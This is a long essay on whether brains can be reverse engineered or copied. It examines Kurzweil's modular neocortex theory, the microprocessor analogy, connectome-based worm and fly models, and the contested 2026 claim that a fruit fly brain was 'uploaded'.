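The recipe view rules out reading the design of a brain from its DNA, because the sequence leaves out the egg, the surroundings and chance, and biologists cannot yet work out what development does with the sequence. It also rules out growing a brain in software from DNA alone. A programmer who supplied everything else might in principle grow one, but would need much of the knowledge that using the genome was supposed to make unnecessary.

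None of this prevents anyone from studying the finished brain. Dawkins's argument that development cannot run backward is about getting from the cake to the recipe, and someone copying the cake does not need the recipe. A brain scanner would have to record a brain in roughly the way the skewer records every crumb of a cake. The recipe view has no bearing on whether such a scan is feasible.

Studying development can also help researchers find general principles. If two healthy mice, or two sides of one mouse, have different connections to the same muscle, a theory of how the muscle works can leave out those differences. Features that development produces reliably despite noise, such as the layers for the two eyes, are better candidates for something the brain needs. Even these may not be necessary, because evolution also preserves some features that are only by-products of how bodies grow.

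Many of the molecules that guide brain development keep working in the adult brain, which creates a difficulty for anyone trying to copy one. mTORC1, which RHEB activates, is also needed to form long-lasting memories, and drugs that block it can stop a rat from retaining what it has just learned. A map of the brain's connections at one moment would not contain the rules by which they change. A copy meant to keep learning would need those rules too, though a short equation might replace the proteins.

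## Whether taking a brain apart reveals how it works

Reverse engineers who can't read the brain's design from DNA have to look for it in developed brains. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, too many to study individually. Kurzweil argued that reverse engineers need to study only the few modules that the brain repeats.

This assumes both that the modules repeat and that scientists can tell what a module does by taking it apart. The cerebellum shows that the first can be true without the second.

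### The cerebellum and the neocortex

Kurzweil's first example of repetition, in the reply that Myers quoted, was the cerebellum, which he said scientists had already "modeled, simulated and tested." His count of ten billion modules is far too high if each module is meant to be complete, because all the output of the cerebellum's cortex leaves through large neurons called Purkinje cells, and a person has only tens of millions of them. But the cerebellum's structure is repetitive, and by the late 1960s physiologists had worked out its main circuit, including which cells excite others and which inhibit them.

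In 1969 David Marr, a British neuroscientist, proposed a theory of what the cerebellum's circuit does. Each Purkinje cell receives signals from more than 100,000 thin fibers and from one thick fiber that winds around it. Marr suggested that the thick fiber carries a training signal. When it fires, it changes whichever thin-fiber synapses are active, so the cell learns to recognize that pattern of input. Marr expected these synapses to grow stronger, while James Albus, an American engineer, expected them to weaken. In the early 1980s Masao Ito's experiments in Japan showed that they weaken. Neuroscientists have known the wiring of the cerebellum, the brain's most repetitive large structure, for over fifty years but only partly understand how it works. They still disagree about how much of its learning happens at these synapses and about what the same circuit contributes to language and thought.

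Kurzweil's claim about the neocortex is bolder. In an interview with O'Keefe (2013), *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, he said that "neocortex is neocortex" and that all of it runs the same algorithm. He described a module of roughly 100 neurons that repeats about 300 million times, although in 2010 he had put the number of cortical modules at a billion. (Even 300 million would need 30 billion neurons, more than the 22 billion that Ganapati gave for the whole cortex.)

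Each module learns to recognize one pattern. First Things' *Kurzweil's Phantasms* gives a simplified example in which one module responds to a vertical line and another to a loop. Together they trigger a higher module that recognizes the letter P. Other modules recognize E, A and R, and a still higher module recognizes the word PEAR. Kurzweil thinks learning builds this hierarchy, so the inborn design would need only the module and some rules for connecting it to others.

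Some experiments support him. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that nerves from the eyes grew into the part of the brain that normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, like those in the visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see. Evidently this part of the neocortex can learn to handle either sound or sight. But the map that formed was less orderly than a normal visual map, so the auditory cortex had kept some of its own properties.

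Most reviewers disliked the theory. Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year* quotes a review by Christof Koch, then chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science. Koch pointed out basic errors of anatomy, such as Kurzweil's mistaking the striatum, which lies beneath the cortex, for cortex. More importantly, he wrote that brains consist of hundreds of distinct types of nerve cell, not "billions of identical LEGO blocks," and that scientists barely understand the cells' elaborate wiring rules.

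Others suspected that Kurzweil had based his theory of the brain on his own inventions. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in an extract reposted by Berfrois, observed that the theory echoes Kurzweil's work on machines that recognize words. Ari Schulman, quoted in The New Atlantis, called the theory a minor variation on decades-old ideas. Prospect's *Delusions of a "besotted technophile"* (2013) identifies the technique as hierarchical hidden Markov models, which Kurzweil's team had developed for speech recognition. The brain might still use something similar, but Kurzweil would need evidence from brains to show it. A letter to The New York Review of Books pointed out that computers and brains may both recognize patterns but do so in different ways.

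The science writer Matt Ridley was more sympathetic, partly because of Kurzweil's record in predicting technology. One common criticism of Kurzweil's theory is also weaker now. According to First Things, critics said that AI systems of this kind succeeded only within narrow boundaries. Large language models now handle a very wide range of tasks, and they consist mostly of dozens of layers that share a design but differ in what they learned in training. So one repeated design can acquire many abilities, which makes Kurzweil's theory more plausible than it looked in 2013. Only evidence from the neocortex can show whether it works this way too.

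### Counting the kinds of cell

Koch wrote of hundreds of cell types. In 2023 several groups published much larger counts. They measured which genes individual cells were using, and computers grouped the cells with similar profiles. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* reports 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, based on more than three million cell nuclei from three donors. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) reports 5,322 clusters in the mouse, 98 percent of them neuronal.

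Mice do not necessarily have more kinds of brain cell than people, because the count depends on how finely researchers divide the cells, and the finest divisions are blurry. When Yao and colleagues had a computer sort the cells again as a check, its accuracy was typically 98 percent for 338 broad groups but 87 percent for the 5,322 clusters. Even 338 groups is a large number, and Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) write in *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain* that this diversity has held back understanding of how brains work.

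The counts weaken Kurzweil's theory less than his general remarks about the brain, because most of the diversity is outside the neocortex. Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reports that the human brain stem and hypothalamus, which control functions such as breathing and hunger, have many more types of neuron than the cortex. Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern in mice. The upper part of the mouse brain, which includes the cortex, has fewer types of neuron than the lower part, though they differ more from one another.

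Someone who wants only to reproduce human reasoning might be able to leave out much of the brain stem. Leaving out structures such as the basal ganglia, which help select actions, would be riskier. Koch criticized Kurzweil for denying that these structures play a part in thinking.

Even within the neocortex, areas differ in their cell types. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and her colleagues at the Allen Institute compared the mouse's visual cortex with an area near the front that helps to plan movements. The two areas had mostly the same types of inhibitory neuron, but most types of excitatory neuron appeared in only one of them. The areas seem to share a common plan with local variations. The finding doesn't settle whether they run different algorithms, because the excitatory cells may differ mainly in where they send their axons.

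### A cubic millimeter of visual cortex

Myers's objection that even neurons of the same type differ in ways that matter carries more weight than any count of neuron types. The best evidence so far on this point was published in 2025 by the MICrONS consortium, a large group of American laboratories. The consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse while it watched videos. It then cut the same cubic millimeter of tissue into very thin slices, photographed them with electron microscopes, and traced more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses.

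By Kurzweil's figures, a piece of cortex this size should contain roughly a thousand modules. Their borders would be hard to draw, because the branches of a single pyramidal neuron spread through a space that holds more than a thousand other cells. In the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, cells that respond most to lines at the same angle lie together in columns, but in mice they are mixed with cells that respond most to other angles. Kurzweil could reply that his modules are groups of neurons that work together and need not have visible borders, but then an anatomist couldn't find them by looking.

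The reconstruction does show regularities. Neurons that respond to similar features of the videos connect to each other more often than their positions alone would predict, both between layers and between areas of the visual cortex. Many inhibitory neurons also target particular types of cell. But the shapes of excitatory neurons vary mostly by degrees, so many do not fall into sharply separate types.

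Myers therefore seems to be right that the differences between neurons matter, since a neuron's connections are related to what it responds to. But a short rule describes much of this variation, as Kurzweil expected. The rule gives only probabilities, and the researchers needed both the map and recordings from the living animal to find it. The rule also doesn't explain how the visual cortex uses these connections to recognize anything.

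### A radio and a microprocessor

Long before they had such maps, biologists worried that they were collecting parts without understanding the whole. In *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) described his own field, the study of how cells kill themselves, in which researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers a year. As a new assistant professor, he had feared that others would discover everything before he could set up his laboratory. Instead, the many findings left authors and reviewers confused.

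Lazebnik imagined biologists trying to learn how a radio works. They would get many identical radios, sort the parts by shape and color, and remove them one at a time. They might also fire metal particles at the radios and see which damaged parts went with which faults. These experiments would show that some parts are essential, but might not help anyone repair a radio that fails because a part is out of tune, because the part looks normal. An engineer can repair it because he has a circuit diagram and knows what values each part should have.

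Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, turned this thought experiment into a real experiment. They used the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari game console. Engineers know exactly how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. Its arithmetic unit can add numbers held in small stores called registers. The unit's adders are built from logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors, which are electronic switches. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience's methods would produce anything like this description.

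A team called Visual6502 had already dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced 3,510 transistors and the wires between them. They used this map to write a simulator good enough to run games. With it, Jonas and Kording could record every transistor at once and break any of them. They had the chip start up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as if it were a behavior of an animal.

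One method sorts the parts of a circuit by how they connect. In the region around three of the chip's registers, it found several "types" of transistor, including some that hold a value from one clock tick to the next and some that reverse a signal. These groups reflect real differences in how the circuit uses its transistors, but physically the transistors are all of one type. The groups did not show that the chip follows instructions.

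Next, Jonas and Kording damaged the chip one transistor at a time, by forcing the transistor to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. Each of these 186 does a small part of some general job, such as addition, and a different game might need it too. A researcher who saw the same pattern in a brain might wrongly conclude that some of the parts were specific to Donkey Kong.

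They also counted each switch from off to on as a "spike," like the pulse of a neuron, and compared each transistor's firing rate with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors fired much more often at particular levels of brightness, much as some neurons fire more often in response to lines at particular angles. None of the five examples they presented had a direct role in setting the brightness. The pattern probably arose because different transistors were active at different stages of the game.

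Some measurements closely resembled those from brains but revealed nothing about the chip's function. Among 64 transistors, hardly any pair tended to switch together, yet the patterns across the whole group were far from what independent transistors would produce. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in brains and often hope that it reveals how neurons interact. The average activity in each region of the chip also had rhythms with a spread of frequencies similar to that of brain waves, but on the chip these rhythms are by-products of the computation.

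Other methods found real facts. Granger causality, which neuroscientists use to guess how brain regions influence each other, compares two predictions of a signal Y:

- one from the past of Y alone;
- one from the past of Y and the past of another signal X.

If adding X improves the prediction of Y, X may be influencing Y. The method correctly showed that the chip's decoder affects a set of status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, which collects results. But when the chip ran Donkey Kong, the method wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and when it ran Pitfall, the method missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

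Finally, Jonas and Kording summarized the activity of all 3,510 transistors as mixtures of six patterns over time. In symbols,

X ≈ WH,

where X is the table of recorded activity, H contains the six patterns, and W gives the amount of each pattern in each transistor. They chose six because that number was the easiest to interpret. Two of the patterns followed the chip's clock signals, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. A student who knew only this would not know that the chip fetches instructions or adds numbers.

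### Marr's three levels

After his work on the cerebellum, Marr turned to vision and, with Tomaso Poggio, distinguished three levels at which someone can understand a system. The table applies them to addition.

| Level | Question | When the chip adds |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve? | Finding the sum of two numbers |
| Algorithmic | How does it represent the problem, and what steps does it take? | Binary digits, added in columns with carries |
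| Implementation | What physical parts carry out the steps? | Gates made of transistors |

A child with a pencil solves the same problem using decimal digits, and a mechanical calculator can solve it using cogs. Since many algorithms can solve one problem, and many devices can run one algorithm, understanding one level doesn't automatically mean understanding the others. The experiments on the chip produced an enormous amount of information about the implementation but very little about the algorithms.

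Kurzweil's theory explains little about how the brain recognizes patterns, because calling a module a pattern recognizer mainly names the problem it solves. Prospect complained that Kurzweil writes of small groups of neurons "recognizing" and "predicting" as though they were people, which leaves out how neurons could do either. Marr became dissatisfied with his own theory of the cerebellum for a related reason. He said that even if it was correct, it didn't explain how to program a mechanical arm.

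### How much the chip resembles a brain

There are good reasons to think a neuroscientist would do better with a brain than with the 6502. The chip is a general-purpose computer, and most of the difference between Donkey Kong and Space Invaders is in the game cartridges, so an analysis of the chip alone could not find it. Nobody loads programs into a brain like this, so what a brain does should depend much more on its own wiring. Jonas and Kording also concede that studying individual cells' preferences is arguably more justified in brains, whose areas are more specialized.

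The diversity of neurons complicates Kurzweil's argument, but it also helps researchers study the brain. The chip's transistors are all alike, whereas types of neuron differ in the genes they use, and researchers can use those differences to switch off one type throughout a region and see what changes. They can also control what an animal sees and give it a simple task. Jonas and Kording only watched games start up, and they acknowledge that their damage experiments would have meant more if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running.

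Other differences should make the chip easier to understand than a brain. It has a few thousand parts, each with three terminals, while a neuron can have thousands of inputs. Nothing in the chip is random, and the experimenters could observe and alter all of it. Its design is also known to have neat levels. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that scientists may understand single neurons fairly well, thanks to Hodgkin and Huxley, but do not know what the modules at the next level are, or whether the brain has such a hierarchy.

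Jonas and Kording saw little reason to expect the same methods to reveal more about brains. That seems too pessimistic about experiments that start from a definite hypothesis, since they note that they could have searched for adders (circuits that add numbers) if they had known the chip had some. They show more convincingly that a method can produce plausible and even true findings about a system without explaining it. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because they already had all of it.

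The chip also shows that copying a system can work even when this sort of analysis fails. The Visual6502 simulator runs games because it reproduces the chip's wiring. Its makers did not need to work out what each group of transistors was for, but they did need to know how a transistor behaves. Nobody understands how each neuron in a brain behaves nearly as well.

### The fly's compass

Neuroscientists have explained at least one circuit in a way that an engineer might accept. In the 1980s researchers found neurons in rats that fire when the head points in a particular direction. In the mid-1990s theorists, including William Skaggs and Kechen Zhang, proposed how such cells could work together. They pictured the cells in an imaginary ring, with one cell for each direction. Each cell excites those with similar directions and inhibits those with very different ones, so activity survives in only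 one place. This "bump" marks the animal's heading.

A simple version of the model is

τ drᵢ/dt = −rᵢ + f(I + Σⱼ w(θᵢ − θⱼ)rⱼ), with w(Δ) = A cos Δ − B.

Here rᵢ is the firing rate of the cell for direction θᵢ, and τ sets how quickly that rate changes. I is a steady background input, and f converts the total input into a firing rate that is never negative. When A is larger than B and both are positive, nearby cells excite each other and opposite cells inhibit each other. The connections depend only on the difference between two directions, so the bump can rest anywhere on the ring.

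To follow a turn, the bump has to move. Another set of cells, active only during left turns, could move it by copying the bump and sending the output slightly further around the ring, by an angle δ. If the bump is at angle φ, the input from these cells is strongest at φ + δ, so the bump shifts that way. A matching set with the opposite offset would handle right turns.

Nobody has found such a physical ring in rats, but flies have one. Mineault (2026) cites it in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* as an example of wiring that captures function. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman watched the ring through a microscope while a fly walked on a floating ball. A single bump of activity moved around the ring as the fly turned, and kept doing so in the dark. Two years later Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to create a second bump, and the first disappeared, as it should if the cells compete.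 The same year, two other groups identified the cells that push the bump left or right. Later electron microscope maps confirmed the offset connections synapse by synapse.

This success involved all three of Marr's levels. The problem is to keep track of a heading, the algorithm moves a bump around a ring, and researchers can point to the cells that do it. But the recordings came before the detailed maps, and the theory came about twenty years before them, so the people who studied the wiring already knew what to look for. Heading is also unusually convenient to study because it is a single angle that an experimenter can measure and control.

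This success may be harder to repeat in mammals. Mineault notes that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring drives their function, whereas much of the mammalian cortex's function comes from learning. Even a fly has to learn which sights go with which positions on its compass ring. A connectome also leaves out the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. These omissions are a bigger problem for models of the whole fly brain.

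### When every connection is known

Artificial neural networks are a closer test case than a chip because, like the brain, they learn by changing their connections. Researchers can read and alter any weight in such a network and run it again, but Jonas and Kording noted in 2017 that complex networks were still opaque. They thought the brain might be hard to understand for the same reason if it learns by anything like gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the network's errors.

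Researchers have made progress since then. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how a model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an intermediate step that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento." This is much better than finding a Donkey Kong transistor, because they predicted the effect of a change and confirmed it. But even with complete access to the model, they reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

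Lillicrap and Kording drew a more hopeful conclusion for neuroscience in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019). A programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to write a network that learns to recognize objects, but the trained network has millions of weights that nobody can easily summarize. The two conjecture that brains are similar, and that the rules of development and learning may be far easier to understand than the adult brain they produce. If so, Kurzweil was right to expect short principles, but a catalog of the adult brain's modules may be a poor place to look for them. Neuroscientists also have to discover the brain's learning rules by experiment, whereas the programmer chose his. Even in the cerebellum, they are still arguing about the rule that Marr proposed in 1969.

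## Copying a nervous system neuron by neuron: the worm and the fly

The engineers who simulated the 6502 chip copied its wiring and knew how a transistor behaves, and that was enough to run the chip's games. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), proposed that people could copy a brain in much the same way. It followed a 2007 workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where both worked.

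On Sandberg and Bostrom's account, a programmer would need a database of the brain's parts and connections, and rules for computing each part's next state from its present state and inputs. A computer would apply the rules repeatedly. Any rhythms that arise from the parts would then appear in the copy, even if nobody could explain what they are for. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that the programmer would need some understanding of the brain to decide which data to collect and to tell whether the copy is right. But that understanding could fall far short of the general theory Kurzweil wanted.

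Much depends on what counts as a part. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, condensed in the table. Neurotransmitters are the chemicals that carry signals across synapses, and ion channels are pores that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane.

| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Modules that process information, or whole brain regions and the links between them |
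| 3 | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Individual spikes and the state of each synapse |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in different parts of each neuron |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7–9 | Also proteins, gene activity and the inner layout of the cell |
| 10–11 | Single molecules, or their quantum interactions |

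A model can stop at one of these levels only if the finer details don't affect what happens above it. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. A program can imitate an old computer by tracking its 0s and 1s, because small variations in the electric currents don't change them. Turbulent water has no such level, since the smallest eddies can affect the largest. If the brain is like turbulent water at every level, they write, emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll, most workshop participants guessed that levels 4 to 6 would be enough, while two thought a first emulation might need elements of level 8 or 9.

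By 2025 there were enough models to require a stricter vocabulary. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, set minimum conditions for calling a model a brain emulation:

- It covers approximately all the neurons. For a "whole brain," this means at least 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the volume.
- Its connections come from an accurate map of synapses.
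- It includes the diversity of cell types.
- Its neurons are at least "point neurons," which have a changing electrical state but no shape.
- It runs at the timescale of spikes, or about a thousandth of a second.

These conditions cover only how a model is built, so a model could meet all of them and still behave wrongly. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a companion to the report, Schons proposes a higher standard for a "biologically faithful" emulation. It also requires detailed neuron shapes, connections that grow and disappear, interacting chemical signals and a virtual body. He thinks no existing model meets it.

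### Forty years with the worm's wiring

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimeter long and has 302 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after more than a decade of tracing cells through electron microscope photographs. No one has yet copied the worm's nervous system, which suggests that a wiring diagram is not enough to do it.

The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, an open-science project that began in 2011. Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018) describe its two linked programs in *OpenWorm*. The first calculates the voltages of neurons and muscle cells and the calcium that builds up in active muscles. The second converts the calcium into contractions of a soft virtual body, which moves through simulated fluid or gel. Researchers can then compare the movement with videos of real worms. In 2018 the virtual body could not yet send signals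 back to the neurons. Sarma and colleagues acknowledged that even simple crawling and swimming remained unexplained.

Their main difficulty was a lack of data about ion channels. OpenWorm models neurons down to these channels, roughly level 5 of the roadmap, using equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's. The equations require measurements of how each type of channel opens and closes. Experimenters had these measurements for only a small minority of the worm's channels, so the modelers had to use figures from related channels in other animals.

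Other groups built models in which neurons and body affect each other. The model in Kim and Shlizerman's *Dynamic Worm* (2018) includes feedback from forces on the body, and Shlizerman and Kim say in a second abstract with the same title (2019) that it covers 279 neurons. The model crawled when the researchers applied waves of force to its body. It also crawled and turned when they injected current into its neurons, but unlike a living worm, it needed them to choose precise combinations.

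BAAIWorm, a later model from China, simulates a worm that zigzags toward food while its neurons respond to its surroundings. Schons calls it and OpenWorm remarkable achievements given their limited funding, but describes the resulting behavior as "limited and often inaccurate."

In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student at Harvard and MIT, says these failures show that a wiring diagram does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. That conclusion is a little hasty, because few people have tried. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation of any kind. Still, the worm has only 302 neurons, and computing power has not been the obstacle. Deng wants to supplement the wiring diagram with the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the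 whole animal as it behaves.

### From a map to a model of the fly

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, and its wiring was mapped much later, yet a simple model of it has arguably worked better. The map came from a project called FlyWire, which sliced and photographed a female fly's brain much as the MICrONS consortium did with mouse cortex. Computers traced the neurons, and people spent 33 person-years correcting the tracing, according to Mineault.

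Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a model of all 127,400 neurons that people had checked by then. They used a computer's guess, based on the photographs, of each neuron's neurotransmitter, and treated neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory. They set the strength of each connection from its number of synapses. They gave every neuron the same leaky integrate-and-fire equations, in which a neuron sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires when it reaches a threshold.

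Let uᵢ be the voltage of neuron i above its resting level, and gᵢ the input it is currently receiving. Then

duᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − uᵢ)/T and dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ/τ,

where T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. The first equation makes the voltage move toward the input, and the second makes the input fade. When neuron j fires, gᵢ jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by

wⱼᵢ = ± 0.275 millivolts × (number of synapses from j to i),

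with a plus sign if j is excitatory and a minus sign if it is inhibitory. If uᵢ reaches 7 millivolts, neuron i fires, returns to its resting level and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

The equations imply that a single spike through n synapses raises the voltage of a resting neuron by at most about 0.043n millivolts. About 160 synapses must therefore be active at nearly the same moment to make a resting neuron fire. Most neurons will fire only if several others fire together, so a connection that looks important on the map may have no effect by itself.

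Shiu and colleagues took all these numbers except the 0.275 from earlier work on flies. They fitted the 0.275 so that a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80 percent of its maximum rate when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the mouthpart that a hungry fly extends toward food. They did no other training.

### Testing the fly model

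Shiu and colleagues made some sensory neurons in the model fire at a chosen rate and watched which others responded. They could also silence a neuron and see what changed. They then compared the results with those from living flies, using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can switch them on or off.

Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight of them could make MN9 fire. The researchers also activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the model and in flies. The model predicted that 11 of these would move the proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did.

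The more interesting tests had answers that nobody knew beforehand. Researchers had thought that Ir94e neurons, a poorly understood class of taste neurons, helped attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, they inhibited MN9. When Shiu and colleagues activated them in flies tasting weak sugar, the flies extended their proboscises less often. As the model had predicted, activating the neurons for bitter tastes still prevented feeding when the sugar was strong, but activating the Ir94e neurons did not.

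In another test, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae had similar numbers of synapses, 103 and 78, onto a neuron that triggers grooming. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly excite this neuron, and recordings from flies confirmed it. Someone reading the map would probably have expected both groups to excite it. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's effect, though the researchers had not yet checked this in a fly.

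Shiu and colleagues could test 164 of their model's predictions, and 91 percent were correct. Eon Systems, a company that later used the model, claimed 95 percent for motor behavior in an announcement quoted in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*. That figure probably comes from the test of 106 types of neuron, where the model got 101 right. But 92 of the 106 had no effect on the proboscis, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been 87 percent accurate. Excluding that test, the model's accuracy was 84 percent. The better evidence is that 10 of the 11 types it predicted would move the proboscis did so, when only 14 of the 106 had that effect.

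Shiu and colleagues also checked that the wiring was responsible. They shuffled the strengths of the connections, keeping the same mix of strong and weak ones, and activated the sugar neurons again. MN9 responded every time with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 simulations with shuffled wiring.

This is the best evidence so far that a map of synapses, with very little else, can predict what a brain does, but it covers a narrow range of behavior. Each simulation lasted one second, every neuron was silent until it received input, and most tests followed short paths from a taste or touch to a movement. The model also doesn't quite meet the 2025 report's conditions for an emulation, because it gives every neuron the same properties and includes only 127,400 of the 139,255 neurons in the finished map, about 91 percent.

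### What the map leaves out

A connectome records which neurons connect and at how many places. The table lists the main things a connectome omits and whether experiments have shown that they affect behavior.

| Missing from the map | Usual substitute in fly models | Shown to matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a synapse excites or inhibits | A guess from its appearance | Yes, in the fly model itself |
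| Exact strength and delay of each synapse | Synapse count and one standard delay | Not much so far for taste in flies |
| Ion channels and resting activity | Identical, silent neurons | Probably, in the fly's feeding circuit |
| Neuromodulators | None | Yes, in worms, flies and crabs |
| Gap junctions, which join cells electrically | None | Yes, in the fly's escape jump |
| Glia, the brain's other main type of cell | None | Yes, in young zebrafish |
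| Plasticity, or changes in connections | Fixed connections | Yes, for anything that involves learning |
| The body | None, or a separate model | Yes, in worms and flies |

The model depends heavily on guesses about inhibition. Glutamate can excite or inhibit in flies, and when Shiu and colleagues treated it as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer inhibited feeding in the model. Synaptic strength seemed less critical, since raising or lowering the fitted constant by 30 percent reduced overall accuracy only to 88 or 85 percent. But the researchers adjusted the sensory input to compensate when they lowered the constant. Both changes also scaled every synapse by the same proportion, so they reveal little about the effect of errors that differ from one synapse to the next.

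The model's mistakes suggest what it leaves out. A neuron called Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis but had no such effect in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by inhibiting a second neuron that normally holds back a third. In the model the second neuron is silent to begin with, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Another neuron, Usnea, is needed for feeding in flies but not in the model. When the researchers switched off a gene in Usnea that cells need to make neuropeptides, the flies fed less, as they did when Usnea itself was silenced.

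Neuropeptides are neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond and that can drift to cells that have no synapse with the neuron that released them. They are also a large part of why the worm's nervous system is hard to copy. In 2023 researchers at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded the others. The wiring was a poor guide to where the signals went, partly because neuropeptides carried some of them.

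A circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters produces different chewing rhythms depending on which neuromodulators reach it, even though its wiring stays the same. Eve Marder and her colleagues also found that quite different combinations of ion channels and synaptic strengths can produce nearly the same rhythm. A copy of a brain may therefore not need to match the original's ion channels and synaptic strengths exactly. But nobody can work out those properties from the wiring and the behavior alone, and two models that behave alike now may react differently to a new chemical or a change in temperature.

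Some behavior depends on gap junctions and glia, though both seem easier to ignore. Gap junctions are hard to see in the images used to make the fly map, but flies with a mutation that removes them from the escape circuit fail to jump when the lights suddenly go out. Glia help zebrafish larvae decide when to give up. A larva in a virtual world where swimming gets it nowhere eventually stops trying, but it keeps swimming if researchers disable certain glia.

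Models of the brain alone also leave out the body's sense of its own movement. In 2012 researchers held the middle of a worm in a narrow curved channel, and the part of the body just behind the channel bent the same way. Each stretch of a crawling worm evidently responds to the bend in front of it, so the wave of movement passes partly through the body. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, mapped a fly's brain together with its ventral nerve cord, which corresponds to our spinal cord. They report that the strongest influences on motor neurons come mainly from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. A fly's leg movements therefore depend heavily on local loops that never reach the brain.

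This evidence doesn't refute the premise of the 2008 roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom said that copying a brain requires knowing its parts and how they interact, and neuropeptides are one of the ways they interact. But the evidence does count against the more popular idea that a connectome is nearly a working brain.

### The "uploaded" fly of March 2026

In early March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a cofounder of Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly beside a display of flickering neurons. The fly walked toward food, stopped to clean off imaginary dust, and ate. Days later Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

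Shiu had by then joined Eon, and its fly was based on his 2024 model. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post from March 10, explains how the brain model is connected to a virtual body called NeuroMechFly. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model and runs the model for 15 milliseconds. It then reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain, including two for steering, one for walking speed, one for grooming, and MN9 for feeding. It passes these commands to the body, which moves for 15 milliseconds and so changes what the fly senses next.

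The brain model controls only when and in which direction the body moves. The leg movements come from controllers that engineers had already trained to imitate walking flies. In a real fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry commands down from the brain. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, an essay critical of the claim, adds that about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn these commands into steps. Eon simulated none of those 15,000. It also fed in signals from a separate model of the fly's visual system, but the post calls these "somewhat 'decorative'" because they barely affected behavior.

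Eon compared its method to predicting a car's motion from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. That is a fair way to study how the brain directs the body, but the video's most lifelike feature was the body's movement, which corresponds to the engine. According to the critical essay, anyone could replace the brain model with three rules (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) and get a video that looked much the same.

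Eon mostly conceded the details but defended the ambition. Its post says that the result does not prove structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behavior. Andregg told Mindplex, for *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, that Eon could not trace the fly's motor neurons because nobody had scanned its body, and that it planned to scan a brain and body together. He also argued that uploading comes in degrees. Shiu told The Transmitter that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

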